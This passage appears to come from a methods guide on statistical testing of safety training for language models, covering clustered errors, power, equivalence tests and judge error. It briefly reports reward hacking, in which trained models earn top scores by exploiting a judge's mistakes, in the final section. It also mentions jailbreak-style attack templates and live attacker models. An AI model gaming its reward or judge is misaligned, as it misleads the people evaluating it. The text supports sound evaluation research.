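The design effect requires a value for r. Miller gives a formula that works directly from the data. To see how it works, suppose the 13 wins and 4 losses fall into the 15 scenarios like this, with no scenario containing both a win and a loss:

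| Wins minus losses in the scenario | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| +3 | 2 |
| +2 | 2 |
| +1 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 |
| −1 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 |

The clustered standard error of the average paired difference is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

Here n is the number of dialogues, d_ic is the paired difference on dialogue i of scenario c, and d̄ is the average difference, 0.15. The two inner sums add up the products of the deviations from d̄ for every combination of dialogues i and j within a scenario. The outer sum adds these totals across scenarios.

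When i and j are the same dialogue, the product is a squared deviation. These squares add up to 15.65, and on their own they would give the ordinary standard error of √15.65/60, or 6.6 points. When i and j are different dialogues, the product is positive if both differences lie on the same side of the average. A scenario with three wins and a tie has deviations of 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 and −0.15. Its squares add up to 2.19 and its cross-products to 3.57.

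Across all 15 scenarios, the cross-products sum to 13.95, which corresponds to an intracluster correlation of 0.30. Adding them to the squared deviations gives 29.6, so the clustered standard error is √29.6/60, or 9.1 points. If the cross-products had summed to zero, the clustered and ordinary standard errors would have been equal.

Miller measured the size of this correction in 2024 with Anthropic models on three public tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. If the clusters within each test were the same size, these ratios would imply intracluster correlations of roughly 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09.

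The three ratios describe single models' scores, and the ratios for paired differences could well be smaller. Part of the correlation between scores on the same passage comes from some passages being harder than others, and pairing would largely remove that part. The software library *evalci* attributes the threefold figure to repeated answers to the same question, but the figure came from different questions about the same passage.

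### Why few clusters cause trouble

Miller's formula estimates uncertainty from the variation between scenarios, so the estimate is imprecise with only 15 scenarios. It also tends to be too low, because the formula measures deviations from the observed average, which lies closer to the data than the true average does. The usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't correct for either problem. If the scenario averages were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval computed this way would contain the true difference about 92% of the time with 15 equal-sized scenarios and about 85% of the time with five.

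Bowyer and colleagues found poor coverage in simulations of clustered tests. They drew a model's overall accuracy as in their unclustered simulations, then drew an accuracy for each cluster around that value and applied it to every question in the cluster. Their settings imply strong clustering, with an average intracluster correlation of about 0.6.

In small samples, the ordinary and clustered normal-theory intervals both missed the intended coverage. Wilson's interval also missed it because it ignores the clusters. Only a Bayesian interval from a model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Its coverage stayed close to the intended level even when the true accuracies came from a distribution different from its prior.

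These simulations estimated one model's accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about paired differences. Bowyer and colleagues also compared the Bayesian interval only with weak alternatives, because they write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. Medical statisticians have several suitable methods, because many trials randomise a small number of hospitals or villages instead of individual patients.

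*Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* simulated two common methods, mixed-effects models and generalised estimating equations. Uncorrected, both gave too many false positives even with as many as 70 clusters, but a small-sample correction brought the false-positive rate to the intended level in every scenario tested.

Published rules of thumb differ on how many clusters are too few. *A validity-guided workflow* puts the threshold at roughly 20, depending on how strong the correlation is and how unequal the clusters are. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* puts it at about 30, and the review in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* treated uncorrected trials with fewer than 40 clusters as at risk of these errors. An experiment with 15 scenarios falls below all three thresholds.

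### Treating the scenario as the unit

The simplest remedy is to average the four paired differences in each scenario and run a paired t test on the 15 averages. For the invented data, the standard error is 9.4 points, the p-value is 0.13 and the interval runs from −5 to 35 points. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* describes this kind of analysis as particularly suitable for very small numbers of clusters because it needs no further correction. When scenarios differ in size, the developer must decide whether to weight scenarios or dialogues equally, because the two averages can differ.

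The sign-flip test also works by scenario. The analyst flips all four differences in a scenario together, which preserves their dependence. Ten scenarios have a non-zero total, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. Of these, 188 give a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.18. Flipping the dialogues one at a time gives 0.049, the same as the exact McNemar test. As with single dialogues, the test needs at least six scenarios with a non-zero total to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

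McNemar's test has a clustered version too. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used the one proposed by Durkalski and colleagues because each patient and relative answered several questions. When all clusters are the same size, the statistic is the squared overall lead divided by the sum of the clusters' squared leads. For the invented data, this gives 9²/35 = 2.31 and a p-value of 0.13, compared with 0.029 for the ordinary chi-squared version.

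*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used the wild cluster bootstrap, a more general method that randomly reverses the signs of whole clusters of regression errors. For a plain paired comparison, this reduces to flipping signs by scenario. The study had 22 tasks, each with several paraphrases and repeated runs. Its main p-value rose from 0.0002 with ordinary clustered standard errors to 0.0018 with the bootstrap. This did not change the conclusion, but the same ninefold increase would have changed it if the first p-value had been 0.02.

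#### Resampling whole scenarios

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole scenarios and keeps all four dialogues of each. For the invented data, it gives a standard error of 9.1 points, the same as Miller's, and an interval from about −3 to 33 points. Its intervals are therefore also too narrow when there are few clusters. *A validity-guided workflow* cites simulations by Jackson (2020) in which corrected standard errors were more accurate than bootstrapping for questions grouped by scenario or passage. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

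*evalci* offers a cluster bootstrap only for confidence intervals. Its function for comparing two models flips signs or resamples one item at a time, and its McNemar test also counts single items. A developer who gave it the 60 rows would get a p-value of about 0.05 however the scenarios were arranged. Giving it the 15 scenario averages instead avoids the problem.

Kaplan resampled whole questions 10,000 times, keeping each question's six wordings together. To check the procedure, Kaplan had each model answer everything twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 versions of the two models, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice for self-interest and once for oversight.

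Comparing a model with itself is a reassuring check on the measurement, but it can't test the adjustment for clustering. The true difference is zero for every question, so the six wordings of a question share no effect that would make their differences correlated. That correlation appears only when fine-tuning affects some questions more than others.

#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of training together with how much that effect varies between scenarios. For paired differences, it can be as simple as

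difference = average effect + scenario effect + remaining noise

When all scenarios are the same size and their effects vary more than noise alone would explain, the model's estimate and standard error match those from the t test on scenario averages. A standard small-sample correction gives the same 14 degrees of freedom. The model is more useful when scenarios differ in size or the analyst wants to include other variables, such as conversation length.

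A statistical model of the raw scores can miss dependence between the score differences of dialogues that share a scenario. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends a statistical model with an effect for each language model, each cluster and each question. The cluster effect is the same for every language model, so it cancels when one language model's score is subtracted from another's. With scenarios as the clusters, the statistical model therefore accounts for some scenarios being harder than others, but not for training helping more in some of them.

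Applied to six models and 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, the statistical model gave a standard error of 1.30 points for a difference, close to the 1.28 points from a paired test that ignored subjects. Mandujano Reyes presents this agreement as a success, and it shows that the statistical model captures the pairing. An earlier version without the question effect gave 1.57 points, close to the unpaired figure. To capture clustering in the differences as well, an analyst can add a scenario effect that varies by model, or fit the simpler formula above.

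Model fitting can also fail on small datasets. Mandujano Reyes reports that a fit to weakly clustered pass-or-fail data can estimate the variation between clusters as exactly zero, so the model ignores clustering. Programs usually flag this as a "singular fit". With 15 scenarios, an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the scenarios don't affect the results.

#### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same layers but puts a prior on every unknown, including the variation between scenarios. It pulls each scenario's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when the scenario has few dialogues. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this approach for repeated answers to prompts within larger groups, with versions for pass-or-fail and graded scores.

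The interval then reflects uncertainty about how much scenarios vary, which Miller's formula treats as known. There is no fixed minimum number of clusters. But with five or ten, the prior for that variation can largely determine the interval's width, so repeating the calculation with a different prior is especially important.

*Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) found coverage close to the target even with few clusters, provided that cluster size was unrelated to the outcome. Developers could easily break that condition by writing extra versions of the scenarios that the untrained model failed. Those scenarios would then be larger clusters with more room for improvement. Writing the same number of versions for every scenario avoids this.

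| Analysis of the invented data | 95% interval | p-value | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring scenarios | 2 to 28 points | 0.02 | Valid only if dialogues are independent |
| Miller's clustered standard error | −3 to 33 points | 0.10 | At least 20 to 40 |
| Cluster bootstrap | −3 to 33 points | – | At least 20 to 40 |
| t test on scenario averages | −5 to 35 points | 0.13 | A handful |
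| Sign flips by scenario | – | 0.18 | Six with a non-zero total |
| Mixed-effects model, corrected | −5 to 35 points | 0.13 | Few; without correction, even 70 may not be enough |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | Depends on the priors | – | No fixed minimum |

None of the analyses that account for scenarios gives a significant result. For a small pass-or-fail test, the t test on scenario averages is a good default because it gives a confidence interval and is easy to check by hand. The sign-flip test is a useful second test because it doesn't assume the averages are normally distributed, though it does assume symmetry under the null hypothesis.

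### Attack templates shared across scenarios

Averaging within scenarios does not remove all dependence between dialogues. Suppose the four versions of each scenario use the same four attack templates: flattery, false authority, repeated insistence and a made-up emergency. Each dialogue then shares its scenario with three others and its template with 14 others. If training worked only against flattery, every scenario average would rise by a similar amount, and the narrow spread of those averages would not show how much the result depended on one template.

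The analysis by scenario is enough if the developers are interested only in the four attack templates. If they want to generalise to other attacks, they have a sample of only four. *A validity-guided workflow* includes code for a crossed random-effects model, which can estimate variation between scenarios and between templates at the same time. Four templates are too few to estimate the variation between templates well, so a table of results for each template would be more informative.

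### Scripted and live adversaries

The methods so far assume matched pairs, but how closely two conversations match depends on who writes the user's side. Even with a script, the match is imperfect, because from the second turn onwards each model also sees its own earlier replies. Scripts can become incoherent, for example when the user thanks the model for instructions it refused to give. Bias is harder to notice. If the script comes from conversations with the untrained model, its later messages are targeted at that model's particular weaknesses, so the trained model may look better than it is.

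A live adversary, usually another language model, responds to each reply, as in the other five multi-turn protocols in *TRACE*. The two conversations then diverge, so they are matched only by scenario. Using the same random seed for the adversary in both doesn't restore the match, because the adversary is responding to different text.

The theory in *TRACE* has the same problem. The paper derives an upper limit on the trained model's risk relative to the original model's, but evaluates both models on the conversation histories that arise with the trained model. As the paper acknowledges, a low limit therefore does not show that the trained model is safer than the original model was in its own conversations.

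The adversary's choices also add noise, because the adversary may find a damaging line of argument against one model and miss it against the other. This weakens the correlation between the two models' scores. If the correlation in the invented data fell from 0.45 to 0.20 while the pass rates stayed the same, the standard error would rise from 6.6 to 8.0 points before any allowance for clustering. Running each scenario several times with both models and averaging the results reduces this noise.

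A live test should measure some of the divergence. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of attacks on medical AI, compared two models under the same live attacker. Their rates of unsafe replies were similar at the first turn (34.8% and 31.8%), but by the fourth turn one rate was 19 times the other, so testing only first replies would have missed nearly all of the gap.

In the same study, one of the attacking models began refusing to continue, which contaminated the results for the third and fourth turns. In a before-and-after test, an attacker that gave up more often against the trained model would make the training look more effective than it was. Developers can check for this by counting the attacker's refusals separately for each version of the model.

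Models differ in whether they do better on live or scripted tests. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested models that try to protect people from scams, both live, turn by turn, and on complete transcripts. Three models, including the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, were better at identifying how the scam worked when they first intervened live than when they had the full transcript, while GPT-4o did better with the full transcript.

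The results in *TRACE* are similarly mixed. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma model, training reduced the attack success rate by an average of 47 points on the two scripted protocols and 31 points on the five live ones. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average reduction was 29 points for both types of protocol. The protocols also use different prompts, so the gap for Gemma may have little to do with live adversaries. Running the same scenarios in scripted and live form, with the trained and untrained models, would distinguish between the two explanations.

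## Sample size, repeated answers and results that show no difference

A test of 60 dialogues can easily miss a real improvement. Before running a test, developers can calculate how large an improvement it would reliably detect, and whether their budget is better spent on more dialogues or on more answers to the same ones.

### The sample-size formula

For a paired comparison, Miller gives the number of independent dialogues needed as

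n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gain that the developers want to be able to detect.
- z_α/2 is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
- ω² is the data noise. It measures how much the gap between the models' average scores varies from dialogue to dialogue, where each average is over many attempts.
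- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction noise.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each model gives to each dialogue.

An observed gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gain were exactly that size, half of all experiments would miss significance by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% would reach significance, so the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 2.80 standard errors.

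With one answer per dialogue, the three noise terms add up to the variance of the paired differences, which is about 0.265 for the invented data. The standard error is 6.65 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 19 points.

| True gain | Power with 60 dialogues | Dialogues needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | 833 |
| 7.5 points | 20% | 371 |
| 10 points | 32% | 209 |
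| 15 points | 62% | 93 |
| 20 points | 85% | 53 |

The figure for five points is slightly too low if the models still disagree on 28% of dialogues. A smaller net gain from the same number of disagreements means a larger variance, so the test needs about 880 dialogues. Dependence within scenarios raises every figure in the last column. For example, the design effect of 1.9 from the previous section would raise 93 dialogues to nearly 180.

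Miller uses the formula to support the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In the worked example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The correct number is 727, because the example uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12, the arithmetic slip described earlier.

#### An earlier warning

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned that language researchers had largely ignored power and recommended estimating it by simulation. For the invented experiment, a developer would assume that 21.7% of dialogues are passed only by the trained model and 6.7% only by the untrained model. The developer would then generate thousands of 60-dialogue tables from those rates and run the chosen version of McNemar's test on each. The share of tables with a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power.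 Unlike Miller's formula, this method accounts for the strictness of the exact test.

Card and colleagues applied their method to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Its smallest test, with 147 items, had an estimated minimum detectable effect of 5.3 points, but the papers that claimed a new best result on it had improved on their baselines by an average of only 1.7. They predicted adequate power for 46% of all the comparisons they examined. At the disagreement rate in the invented data, 147 dialogues could detect only gains of about 12 points or more. The GLUE figure is lower because leading models disagree on fewer items, about 5% judging by that figure.

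They also advise against calculating power from the observed result. The 62% in the table applies only if the true gain is 15 points, which the experiment cannot establish. Using the observed gain in place of the true one restates the p-value, since a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%.

### How low power inflates published gains

Suppose training raises the pass rate by 7.5 points, and many teams each test it on 60 dialogues. With a standard error of 6.65 points, an observed gain must be at least 13 points to be significant, and about one team in five gets a significant result. Nearly every significant result therefore overstates the true gain by a factor of 1.7 or more. The teams with significant results would report an average gain of nearly 17 points, about 2.2 times the true gain.

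*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026) measured this inflation in simulated clinical trials with two separate groups of patients and a true effect of half a standard deviation.

| Power | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true difference |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.41 |
| 30% | 1.78 |
| 20% | 2.12 |
| 10% | 2.86 |

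At 20% power, fewer than 1% of the significant positive estimates were within 25% of the true value, and 57% were more than twice the true value. Jaksic and colleagues also calculated the more common "type M error", which was 2.35 at that power. It averages standardised effects and ignores their signs, so significant results in the wrong direction increase it instead of partly cancelling out. It can also exceed 1 without selection for significance, so Jaksic and colleagues prefer the raw figures in the table as a measure of the effect of selection.

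In a small test, noise and flexible analysis can make a small effect statistically significant, and the estimate of that effect is then inflated. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to think that a significant result from a small test is especially impressive because the test had little chance of producing one.

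The inflation comes from selecting results by their significance. The average estimate across all the teams, including those with non-significant results, would be 7.5 points. If the developers of the invented model would have published their 15-point gain whatever its p-value, they have no particular reason to reduce it. A reader who sees only significant gains should expect many of them to shrink when someone repeats the test.

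### More dialogues or more answers

Extra answers to the same dialogue reduce only the prediction noise, so how much averaging helps depends on how much of the 0.265 is prediction noise. We cannot estimate that share from the invented experiment because it has only one answer per dialogue. The table gives the minimum detectable effect with 60 dialogues under two assumptions about that share.

| Answers per dialogue from each model | Prediction noise is one third of the variance | Prediction noise is two thirds |
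|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 points | 18.6 points |
| 4 | 16.1 points | 13.2 points |
| 10 | 15.6 points | 11.8 points |
| Unlimited | 15.2 points | 10.8 points |

Ten answers to each of 60 dialogues gives 600 answers per model. Using 600 different dialogues with one answer each would reduce the minimum detectable effect to 5.9 points, because new dialogues reduce both kinds of noise. Repeated answers are still useful because generating them usually takes much less work than writing good new scenarios.

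In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This example also uses the mistaken variance. With the correct variance, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so averaging helps slightly more than Miller calculated.

#### Wang's measurements

Wang measured both kinds of noise on real tests with a method called all-pairs comparison. The method computes the variance of the paired differences for every pair of models with reasonably similar scores on a test. If the models answered each question several times, it also splits that variance into data noise and prediction noise. The study covers more than 100,000 model pairs.

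On many tests, the paired standard error is close to a single model's, so a developer can plan an experiment before training, using the untrained model's pass rate. If that model passes 50% of dialogues, the estimated variance is 0.25 and the minimum detectable effect with 60 dialogues is 18 percentage points, close to the 18.6 calculated from the full table.

Wang explains the rule with a simple statistical model. In this model, each question has its own chance of being passed, which is the same for both language models, and most of these chances are near 0% or 100%. If the chances follow a U-shaped Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, the variance of the difference between the two language models' scores is exactly p(1 − p), the same as the variance of one language model's scores. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests when language models are close to guessing.

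Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would then make it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large as with one answer per question.

Wang's example of the combined benefit is HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

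| Comparison | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

These are the smallest observed differences that would reach significance. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

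Kaplan found a similar pattern in questions about self-interest, which don't test correctness. In six comparisons between fine-tuned versions of two small models, randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in the paired differences. Variation in the difference from question to question accounted for at most 25%. This limited evidence suggests that repeated answers can help in tests of behaviour too.

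#### Measuring prediction noise

Wang recommends measuring prediction noise by calculating the variance between answers to each question and then averaging over the questions. Another common method is to run the whole test several times and take the spread of the total scores, but this estimate is very imprecise with only a few runs. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the total-score estimate had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate.

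Neither method measures data noise, because every run uses the same questions. Close agreement between runs therefore does not show how well the model would do on other dialogues.

#### What averaging cannot fix

Even with a thousand answers per dialogue, the sample would still be 60 dialogues. Averaging the answers also doesn't correct for scenarios that are too similar, a judge that keeps making the same mistake, or the luck of a single training run.

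Collecting repeated answers can also make unimportant differences statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the one-point difference becomes significant even in a test with only 100 questions.

Average scores can also hide how failures are spread. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but the first can eventually solve everything if someone can check its attempts. An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts in the same way. Suppose two models each fail 10% of attempts on adversarial dialogues, one at random across all 60 dialogues and the other always on the same six.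 An attacker who tried each dialogue 20 times would make the first model fail at least once on about 88% of them, and the second on 10%.

#### Why not lower the temperature?

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and lowering it to zero makes replies almost deterministic. Miller advises against doing this to remove prediction noise unless the developers want to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

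Suppose that, at normal temperature, a model's chances of answering different true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%. The variance between questions triples to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature zero all of it is data noise, which repeated answers cannot reduce.

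The average score can change as well. If the chances were spread evenly between one third and 100%, the model would average 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero. Lowering the temperature could therefore raise the score of the trained or untrained model more than the other's. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem either because, as Wang points out, it works only for exactly the same model, and training changes the model.

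### When the difference is not significant

If training raised the pass rate by 15 points, an experiment with 60 dialogues would fail to detect it 38% of the time. A non-significant result therefore does not show that training had no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) searched one psychology journal and found the words "no effect" in 108 articles. In almost all of them, the only basis for that conclusion was a non-significant result.

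Comparing the observed difference with the minimum detectable effect does not help. The invented gain of 15 points is below the minimum detectable effect of 19 but is still significant under most versions of McNemar's test. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, explains that this comparison only restates the p-value. It reports a 27.6-point effect, with a minimum detectable effect of 34.9 points, as an estimate with an interval instead of a finding.

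#### An equivalence test

To show that a difference is negligible, developers must first decide how large a difference would matter. Lakens recommends two one-sided tests, which work as follows for a margin of five points:

1. Test whether the data rule out a true loss of five points or more.
2. Test whether they rule out a true gain of five points or more.
3. Conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

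The two tests give the same result as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each test is one-sided with a 5% error rate.

Suppose the developers of the invented model also want to know whether training made it less helpful with harmless requests, and they choose the five-point margin before testing. On 60 requests, the trained model fails three that the untrained model handles and handles two that the untrained model fails. The exact McNemar p-value is 1, but the 90% interval from Tango's method runs from about −9 to +5 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of helpfulness well beyond the margin.

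The developers then test 300 new requests and find 14 losses and 11 gains. The observed difference is −1 point, with a 90% interval from −3.9 to +1.8 points. The two one-sided tests give p-values of 0.014 and 0.001, so the models are equivalent within five points.

When the true difference is zero, the number of pairs needed for an equivalence test is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² × disagreement rate / margin²

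Here z_α is 1.645 and, for 80% power, z_β/2 is 1.28. β is halved because the estimate could miss the margin on either side. With the 8.3% disagreement rate, the developers need 286 requests. If they care only about a loss of helpfulness, they can run just the first test, which needs 207 requests. The adversarial dialogues have a disagreement rate of 28%, so showing equivalence within five points would take about 970 dialogues.

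*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies equivalence tests to language models compressed to reduce running costs. Its formula for the number of test items uses 0.84 where Lakens's uses 1.28. Using 0.84 suits a one-sided test, but it gives an equivalence test about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. For a typical disagreement rate of 12% and a margin of two percentage points, the paper's formula gives 1,855 items, while Lakens's gives about 2,570.

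This error does not affect Singh's audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None of the 16 claims had a numerical margin stated in advance, and item-by-item results for the tasks in question were not released for any of them. Singh also found that in 128 of 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the two models succeeded on different items, so equal averages do not imply the same behaviour on each dialogue.

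#### Choosing the margin

When there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This is a weak standard for safety tests, because smaller tests have wider margins. With 60 adversarial dialogues, the developers could call the models equivalent even though their pass rates might differ by nearly 19 percentage points. The developers should base the margin on the harm a difference would cause and set it before seeing the results.

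A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solved the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of ten points. Four models showed significant differences on McNemar's test, with 900 matched puzzles per model, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points and all four models passed the equivalence test. This result and the invented examples together cover the four possible outcomes that Lakens describes.

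| | Equivalent within the margin | Not shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | Four models in *NOLLI* | The 60 adversarial dialogues (90% interval: 4 to 26 points) |
| No significant difference | The 300 harmless requests | The 60 harmless requests |

### An instrument for detecting drift

Kaplan combines these methods in a test for unwanted changes in a model's disposition (its stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts human oversight). Kaplan adapted the test from one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which checked whether methods for running a model more efficiently made its answers worse.

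The earlier test used a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, chosen before the experiment. With 220 prompts, a model compressed to 4-bit precision tested as equivalent to the original. The 220 prompts gave an interval of ±0.11 points, and Kaplan calculated that ±0.2 would take about 70 prompts and ±0.05 about 1,100.

The newer test starts with the null comparison described in the previous section, then estimates how much of the variability comes from each source. The language model that classified the answers contributed only 2% to 16%, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

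Kaplan multiplies the standard error by 2.8 to get the minimum detectable change. With the 30 self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasoned before answering. It gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, so its scores varied little. The minimum detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points when the same model answered without reasoning, and 8 to 11 points for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

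Comparing models on failures that are already rare requires far larger tests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

For results that showed no significant change, Kaplan reports a bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. The Qwen model's self-interest score was 1.2 points lower after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 75% harmful than after fine-tuning on correct advice alone. The 90% interval for this difference ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was 2.9 points, within a reference margin of five. For the Llama model, fine-tuning on correct advice gave a change of −2.2 points with a bound of 8.6, so the true change could still be larger than five points.

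Kaplan acknowledges that the margin for this test, unlike that for the earlier one, was not fixed before the measurements. Reporting the bound reduces the problem because readers can compare it with their own margin. However, the 2.9-point bound does not account for differences between servers, which changed the unmodified model's score by up to about 3 points. Adding that much would raise the bound above the five-point margin.

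The bound also applies only to the settings Kaplan tested. When the same fine-tuned Qwen model answered without reasoning first, its self-interest score was 30 points worse than that of the model fine-tuned on correct advice.

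## Errors made by automated judges

The calculations so far treat every recorded pass or fail as correct. But the judge is often a language model, and it sometimes passes a bad reply or fails a good one. These mistakes can make a real gain look smaller or show a gain where there is none, and adding dialogues does not remove them.

Two rates describe the accuracy of a pass-or-fail judge. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge passes a reply that deserves to pass. Specificity is the probability that it fails a reply that deserves to fail, and one minus specificity is the false-pass rate. In practice, careful human raters usually decide what a reply deserves, and they make mistakes too.

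### Equal errors shrink the gain

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, relate a model's true pass rate θ to the rate that the judge reports:

reported rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives:

reported difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

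The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, J is 0.7, so a true gain of 21 points appears as 15. If the judge of the 60 invented dialogues had these rates, the reported pass rates of 65% and 50% would correspond to true rates of about 64% and 43%.

A judge like this can't create a gain where there is none, so the significance test remains valid, but the test loses power. A true gain of 15 points would appear as 10.5, and the chance of detecting it with 60 dialogues would fall from 62% to about 35%.

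Kaplan argues that before-and-after tests can work with an imperfect judge, because biases that are the same for both versions of the model cancel. This holds for a judge equally lenient with both, although the measured gain still shrinks by the factor J. It is harder to know whether the judge's biases stay the same after the model is trained.

### Unequal errors can create a gain

Suppose both models truly pass half the dialogues and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Training changes the model's style, perhaps making its replies more polite and cautious, and the judge's false-pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The reported pass rates are then:

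- Untrained model: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%
- Trained model: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

The five-point gain comes entirely from the judge's errors, so testing more dialogues makes a false finding more likely. The gain would be statistically significant about 12% of the time with 60 dialogues and about 80% of the time with 833, the number that gives 80% power to detect a real five-point gain.

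Unequal errors can also hide an improvement. If training raised the true pass rate from 50% to 60% but the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.75 while its specificity stayed at 0.9, the reported pass rate would fall from 50% to 49%.

Training may remove the most blatant failures and leave the subtle ones, which any judge is more likely to miss. The judge's false-pass rate, the share of failed replies it passes, would then be higher for the trained model even if the judge treated a given reply the same way whichever model wrote it.

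A developer can calculate how unequal the errors would have to be to explain a whole result. For the invented data, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and no true gain, the false-pass rate would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.4 to produce all 15 points. That is a big rise, but style alone can have a large effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of model outputs and found that the share of harmful outputs that safety judges missed rose by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset. If the models truly fail half the dialogues, a rise of that size would produce a false gain of 12 points.

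*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the reply. For plain harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of replies from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Guessing would give 50%. People labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which are harder to judge, so these figures understate accuracy on ordinary replies.

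If a judge's error rates differ between two models, it can rank the worse model higher. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges put it more than 11 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. One judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A judge's errors may well be more alike for a model and its further-trained copy than for these two models, which come from different developers.

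### When the judge resembles the reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give replies that earn a high reward, including bad replies that the reward judge wrongly approves. If the evaluation judge makes the same mistakes, training raises that judge's false-pass rate.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used scores from language-model judges to train models of four to eight billion parameters, then evaluated the models with a separate, larger judge. When the training judges scored responses without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the highest possible score from those judges, but their scores from the separate judge fell.

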